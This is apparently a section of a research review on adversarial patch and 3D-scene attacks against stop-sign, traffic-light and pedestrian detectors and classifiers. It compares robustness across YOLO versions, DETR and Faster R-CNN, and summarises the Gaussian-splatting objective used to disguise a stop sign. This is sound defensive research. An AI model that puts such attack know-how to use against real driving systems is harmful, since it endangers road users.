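To test whether newer detectors are more robust, researchers have to keep the attack the same and change only the model. Showing one printed pattern to several detectors is not quite enough, because a detector can resist a patch simply by being unlike the surrogate, the model used to design the patch. Researchers can get a better test by running the same attack program on every model or by using an attack designed without a detector.

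The best comparison on stop signs found that newer YOLO versions were no more robust, but it altered the scene digitally instead of using a printed patch. Tests on pedestrians, traffic lights and sign classifiers give mixed results. None of them shows whether a sign detector's robustness comes from its design or its training.

### A stop sign that looks like a clock

In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), Hull, Yang and colleagues altered a stop sign in a 3D scene made with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour that a computer can draw from any camera position. Each blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, normally to reproduce reflections. They used this feature to give an object a false appearance from some directions only.

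They first render the sign from about 25 positions. An image generator edits these pictures so that the sign shows a clock or a soccer ball, and a program then adjusts the scene to match them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha \sum_{c \in A} L\big(I_\theta(c), \tilde{x}_c\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{c \in B} L\big(I_\theta(c), I_0(c)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the blobs' properties, $I_\theta(c)$ is the altered scene from camera position $c$, $I_0(c)$ is the original scene, and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the edited picture. $L$ measures the difference between two images. The first sum covers the positions from which the sign should look false, and the second covers those from which it should look normal. The formula includes no detector's score, so all detectors are tested on the same images and none was used as the surrogate.

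The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) from the paper's 2026 revision, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The rate counts only views in which the detector found the clean sign, at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Views with the clean sign detected | ASR, clock | ASR, soccer ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 123 | 48.0% (39–57) | 19.5% (13–27) |
| YOLOv5 | 120 | 48.3% (39–58) | 40.0% (31–48) |
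| YOLOv8 | 117 | 58.1% (49–67) | 47.9% (38–56) |
| YOLO11 | 114 | 63.2% (54–72) | 51.8% (43–61) |
| DETR | 128 | 53.9% (45–63) | 38.3% (30–47) |
| Faster R-CNN | 105 | 83.8% (76–90) | 46.7% (37–56) |

With both pictures, the ASR rises with each newer YOLO version. The intervals for YOLOv3 and YOLO11 overlap slightly for the clock but are far apart for the soccer ball. Hull and colleagues warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, because neighbouring views look very similar. The newer versions also had lower absolute recall, which with the clock was 44% for YOLOv3 and 30% for YOLO11.

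This result does not show that YOLO has become easier to fool with a patch, because the attack replaces the face of the sign, whereas RP2's stickers leave the word "STOP" legible. A detector that reports no stop sign when the sign shows a clock is arguably right, so a version that relies more on the face of the sign could score worse on this test. The result does contradict the idea that newer versions recognise a stop sign from its outline and surroundings regardless of what is on its face.

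The differences between detectors may also depend on views where the false picture is incomplete. In a separate check on views that the generator edited directly, the attack succeeded in 100% of views on all four YOLO versions, 96.7% on Faster R-CNN and 92.9% on DETR.

The attacker in this scenario publishes an altered scene file, and developers who train or test a driving system in it get misleading results. Hull and colleagues leave tests of printed objects to future work. Their stop-sign test also used only one sign, so the sample of scenes is small even though each detector was tested on about a hundred views.

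### Boxes, resolution and model size

YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 start from anchors, which are preset box shapes that the network adjusts to fit an object. YOLOv8 is anchor-free and predicts the distances from a grid point to the four edges of the box. It also has no separate score for whether any object is present, the score that attacks such as FTE try to lower. A patch made to lower that score may have little effect on YOLOv8, but an attacker can recompute the patch to target the class score instead.

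Anchor-free heads also make fewer predictions. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 makes three at each point of three grids, and YOLOv8 makes one:

$$3\,(80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2) = 25{,}200 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2 = 8{,}400$$

A hiding attack has to suppress every prediction that covers the sign, and the newer design produces fewer of them. The practical difference is probably small, because the three predictions at one point use the same image features and tend to fail together.

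Tests on pedestrians give some idea of whether old patterns fail on anchor-free models because of the model or the pattern. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) put patterns computed on YOLOv2 on the clothes of simulated pedestrians and ran the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 on the images. With six of the seven older patterns, all three detectors found at least 92% of the pedestrians. With the team's new pattern, also computed on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 missed 36% of them, YOLOv10 missed 33% and YOLOv12 missed 8%.

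The older patterns therefore failed on YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 at least partly because they were weak. A change of surrogate cannot explain the difference, and neither can the patterned area, which the team kept the same. If the team had replayed only the six older patterns, all three detectors would have looked almost immune.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that their attack is more effective against YOLOv10 because this version does not use non-max suppression and has no spare boxes. Their results do not support this, since YOLOv10 missed slightly fewer pedestrians than YOLOv8.

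Higher input resolution lets a detector find a sign from farther away, which gives a car more time to react. It also gives the detector more detail of the patch at a given distance, which could help the attacker. The default input has grown only from 608 pixels in the version of YOLOv2 that Eykholt and colleagues attacked to 640 in YOLOv8, but newer versions add finer grids for small objects.

Researchers can also misjudge a patch by computing it at one resolution and testing it at another. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that pedestrian patches computed on photographs about 600 pixels wide did poorly on driving images at least 1,200 pixels wide. People take up a smaller part of such images, so the patch has less influence on the detector. The team placed half of its training photographs on a canvas of 1,920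 by 1,920 pixels without enlarging the people, and changed the attack's objective. Together, these changes raised the average ASR of a patch computed on YOLOv2 from 40.0% to 52.7% over seven driving datasets. Detectors had therefore seemed more robust on high-resolution images partly because the patch was poorly suited to those images.

The same study compares older YOLO versions fairly cleanly, because some of its patches come from surrogate models outside the YOLO family. The table shows the share of people that each detector detected without a patch but missed with one.

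| Detector | Patch computed on Faster R-CNN | Patch computed on SSD |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 74.3% | 84.1% |
| YOLOv4 | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 43.4% | 40.9% |

YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 resisted both patches better than YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 did, which is evidence of a real improvement, at least for pedestrians. But YOLOv5 did no better than the older YOLOv4. The smaller "tiny" model of each version lost 13 to 27 percentage points more than the full model. This adds to the doubts about Li and colleagues' replay, which compared models of unequal size.

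The gap between YOLO versions also depends on how attack success is measured. By the usual definition, an attack succeeds if the box overlaps the person too little, although a car would probably still brake for a badly placed box. Cao and colleagues propose counting the images in which at least one person has no box touching them. By that measure, YOLOv5's advantage over YOLOv2 shrinks from 16 points to 6 for the patch computed on Faster R-CNN. The usual definition has the same problem with stop signs, because a box around half a sign can still make a car stop.

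Cao and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2, a transformer detector built for speed. They conclude that their patches outperform earlier ones across all 11 detectors. This comparison between attacks does not establish that the newest detectors are the hardest to fool.

### Does attention protect a detector?

Attention could either help a detector recognise a patched sign from its surroundings or extend the patch's influence. Huang and colleagues think attention helps at short range but less at long range, where it spreads over too much of the image.

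The clearest evidence that attention protects against patches comes from image classifiers. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten existing patches to ordinary photographs and tested ten classifiers on them. The two attention-based models, ViT and Swin, each lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-50, a conventional network with nearly the same accuracy on clean images, lost 22 points. However, other researchers had computed the patches on three older conventional networks, so ViT and Swin may have done better because the patches were made for a different kind of model.

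Comparing transfer in both directions can help separate these explanations. If two detectors were merely different, patches should transfer about equally badly either way. Huang and colleagues found that their pedestrian patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded in 16% to 62% of cases on Deformable DETR, a later variant of DETR, while the pattern computed on Deformable DETR succeeded in about 74% of cases on YOLO models. The difference between the detectors therefore cannot by itself explain why Deformable DETR resisted the YOLO patterns.

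One possible explanation is that Deformable DETR is harder to fool, so a pattern that works on it has to disrupt features that many detectors use. But the YOLO patterns did even worse on Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 4% to 30%. By the same reasoning, Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector older than every YOLO version in the test, would be the most robust. The 4% rate is no higher than the roughly 6% that plain grey or random-noise clothing achieved on Faster R-CNN in another of the team's tests.

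Faster R-CNN was the easiest detector to fool with the clock in ComplicitSplat and the hardest to fool with the YOLO patterns here. Its robustness evidently depends on the attack, so a ranking of architectures under one attack does little to predict their ranking under another.

Results for newer attention-based models are just as inconsistent. YOLOv12 resisted the YOLOv2 clothing patterns much better than YOLOv8 did, but in Sya'ban and colleagues' digital sign test, YOLO12x lost more mAP than the YOLOv8 surrogate. The two tests used different model sizes and surrogates, and neither used a patch computed on YOLOv12.

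The earlier sign tests with DINO, YOLOS and DETR have not settled the question either.

### Training data

*Fool the Stoplight* attributes part of YOLOv8's slight advantage over YOLOv7 to augmentation, the random alteration of training photographs. Augmentation shows a detector many partly hidden objects, so the detector may learn to recognise a sign from the part that a patch leaves uncovered. The study recomputed its traffic-light patches for each model, which makes the comparison fairer than reusing the same patches, but it gives no figures for the gap. It also trained RT-DETR models on traffic lights and tested them on clean images, but it attacked only YOLO models.

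The amount and variety of training data could also matter. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained the same networks on two datasets and ran the same attack program on each. LISA has 6,834 images of US signs in the 16 classes they used, and GTSRB has 51,839 images of German signs in 43 classes. All the networks are classifiers, so the results do not cover finding a sign in a street scene.

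The team computed an inconspicuous pattern that looks like dirt or graffiti, and a more visible one. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each network gave the sign the wrong label chosen by the attacker.

| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
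| LISA-CNN (0.7 million parameters) | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN (16.6 million) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN (0.9 million) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that networks trained on LISA are generally easier to fool than those trained on GTSRB, and believe this is because LISA is smaller. The results for the inconspicuous pattern fit this well, with a mean success rate of 51% for the LISA networks and 1.5% for the GTSRB networks. With the visible pattern, the means are much closer, at 54% and 48%. The 48% comes mostly from CNN-STN, a network with a module that straightens the image of the sign. The visible pattern fooled CNN-STN every time when it was trained on GTSRB, but never when it was trained on LISA.

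A simple effect of dataset size does not easily account for that reversal, and the team does not explain it. The team also writes that attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of the four printed tests, but the paper's results table shows only one success.

GTSRB has about 7.6 times as many images as LISA but only 2.8 times as many per class. It also has more classes, which makes it harder to force one particular wrong label. The success rate counts only that label, so a network that mistook the stop sign for a third sign would appear to have resisted the attack. In the digital tests, some networks trained on GTSRB misclassified even clean signs.

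*Fool the Stoplight*, which Pavlitska and Zöllner also worked on, gives weak evidence that the number of classes affects vulnerability. Of its four traffic-light datasets, BSTLD was the easiest to attack. BSTLD has 5,093 training images and only 4 classes, while HDTLR has fewer training images (4,188) but 16 classes. The researchers suggest that BSTLD's small number of classes could explain its vulnerability, but the images also differ in other ways, such as the size of the lights.

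The classifier study shows more clearly that results depend on the choice of test model. LISA-CNN, the network on which Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated their earlier classifier attack, was the easiest of the three to fool when trained on LISA. Pavlitska and colleagues also ran digital tests on five general-purpose image classifiers and found them much less vulnerable overall. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both kinds of pattern, although the attacks worked on ResNet18 and EfficientNet. Some of the early success against classifiers was therefore due to an unusually weak target. The general-purpose networks date from about the same period as the early attacks, so the difference does not reflect progress over time.

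None of these studies trains one sign detector on different amounts of data and then attacks each version. Researchers could do this fairly simply by training the same network on a quarter, a half and all of one dataset, with the classes unchanged.

The effect of pretraining on more images is equally unclear. The extra images could teach a detector to recognise worn or partly covered signs, but pretraining could also help the attacker, because detectors that start from the same pretrained network may share its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues used COCO-trained versions of all eight of their detectors, so their comparison cannot show the effect of a larger dataset.

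Hingun and colleagues made small patches almost useless against Faster R-CNN by training it adversarially, without changing its architecture. This result is still the strongest evidence that training matters.
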